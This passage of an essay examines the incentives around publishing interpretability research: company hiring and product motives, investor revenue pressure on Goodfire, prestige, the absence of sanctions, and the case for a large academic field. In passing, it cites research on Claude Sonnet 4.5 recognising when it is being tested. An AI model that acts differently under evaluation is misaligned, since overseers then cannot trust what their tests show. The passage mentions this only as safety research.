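Companies have several reasons to pay for interpretability. Delaney and colleagues think that impressive interpretability work helps a company hire technical staff, even if most customers never notice it. If governments require AI decisions to be explainable, a company that understands its models will have an advantage, but companies might also invest less if they fear that progress in interpretability will encourage such rules. Finally, a better understanding of models makes it easier to design more useful ones, and Delaney and colleagues cite Hyena as an example. This gives companies a reason to invest in the same work that worries supporters of the norm.

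Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued in 2023 about how much this matters. One objected that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid capability advances. Another answered that critics shouldn't treat the company as a single unit, because its interpretability team was clearly not working towards such advances. The first replied that an organisation's incentives had proved a more reliable basis for predictions than a team's intentions. In their experience, people who claim that a team has totally different goals from its employer are usually wrong, unless the team is very independent and mostly works remotely.

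The sceptic meant the pressure to excite colleagues who work on capabilities, and thought it was substantial but probably not the main influence on the team. Another participant thought the team would love to understand networks much better without making them any smarter, and that the company also valued the research partly for its possible competitive benefits. This participant could accept the arrangement if the researchers had some power inside the company and good reason to expect the company to use any resulting capabilities responsibly.

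That last account fits the later evidence best. Anthropic's team has produced work with clear safety value, such as the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, but the incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe are also real. The team's aims and the company's are compatible as long as the same projects serve both. They conflict when a finding would make models cheaper or a safety project would delay a product, and outsiders rarely see how a company decides such cases. Delaney and colleagues also note that companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rise, so a team's independence in 2023 is weak evidence that it is independent now.

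### Investors, prestige and the lack of sanctions

Revenue matters to a start-up from the beginning. In its funding announcement, Goodfire wrote that interpretability is critical to models that are powerful as well as steerable and safe. It named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners, and invited organisations that want custom "frontier models" to get in touch. Its two main lines of business are intentional design and scientific discovery.

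At $1,000 per user per month, Goodfire would need about 8,300 paying users of its Silico platform to earn $100 million a year. One estimate put the number of safety researchers in 2023 at 300. Even if that number has grown tenfold, most of the users would have to be people who build models for purposes other than safety research. Some will want to remove faults and others will want better performance, and a company that sells to both has little reason to turn the second group away.

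Prestige can have a similar effect even when no money is involved. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts writes that people in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He responds partly by listing improvements to models, because the sceptics respect these. A researcher who wants recognition from the wider field may learn to choose projects that lead to such improvements.

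Nobody has measured how strong this attraction is. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter said that anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible would want to hire Olah, and predicted that leading engineers would rank some of his writing among the ten most useful things to read. Another put the odds at about four to one against this and expected the engineers to recommend advice on debugging and software libraries. The first commenter would bet only at odds of two to one in their own favour, so neither was confident in the prediction, and they never surveyed engineers to test it.

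The field also has no sanction for breaking the norm. Conjecture could dismiss an employee who leaked a secret, but no one can expel a researcher from interpretability. A researcher whose finding leads to a faster architecture is more likely to receive citations and job offers than criticism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* counts such results as successes, so by its standard the work would be an example to follow.

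Without sanctions, growth can weaken the norm even if everyone who first held it still does. Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher who ignores the norm has a 0.1% chance per year of finding and publishing a particular risky insight. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 0.5% with 5 such researchers and about 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Withholding the insight therefore delays its publication much less in the larger field. Restraint would still delay insights that require rare skills or access to a company's private models.

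### The case for a large field with a looser norm

Some people would accept weaker norms so that the field can grow. In the 2023 discussion, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne argued that alignment work cannot speed up by several orders of magnitude unless it recruits many existing academics and their students. The mathematician favoured recruiting aggressively, while acknowledging that success would weaken the influence of LessWrong's norms on matters such as publishing.

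Openness helps with this recruitment. Hobbhahn and Chan list movement building as a main benefit of publishing, because people outside alignment may discover the field through conference papers. A commenter added that many experienced academics see the field's goals as too ambitious, and that published successes could change their minds. Another feared that the field would look sinister to outsiders if it stopped sharing its work, and would put off people who want colleagues to talk to.

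Academics can also contribute a lot without a large company's resources. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability suits universities especially well because researchers can improve its techniques without using the largest models. Academics have no product to sell, so they avoid one of the pressures on company teams, though they still face pressure to get cited.

This is a strong argument against requiring strict adherence to the norm from anyone who joins the field. A rule that excluded everyone interested in capabilities would keep out most of the people able to check and improve the tools, and they could do the same research elsewhere under another name. The argument is weaker against milder measures, such as a mentor's question or a funder's condition, which would deter few recruits and don't require agreement about existential risk.

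Soares, posting as So8res, said he wrote about the danger mainly to keep it acceptable to say that interpretability research involves a tradeoff. He allowed that the reasons for openness might outweigh the danger. His request is modest enough for a field of thousands to meet, as long as newcomers hear about the tradeoff from people they respect before they have a result to publish.
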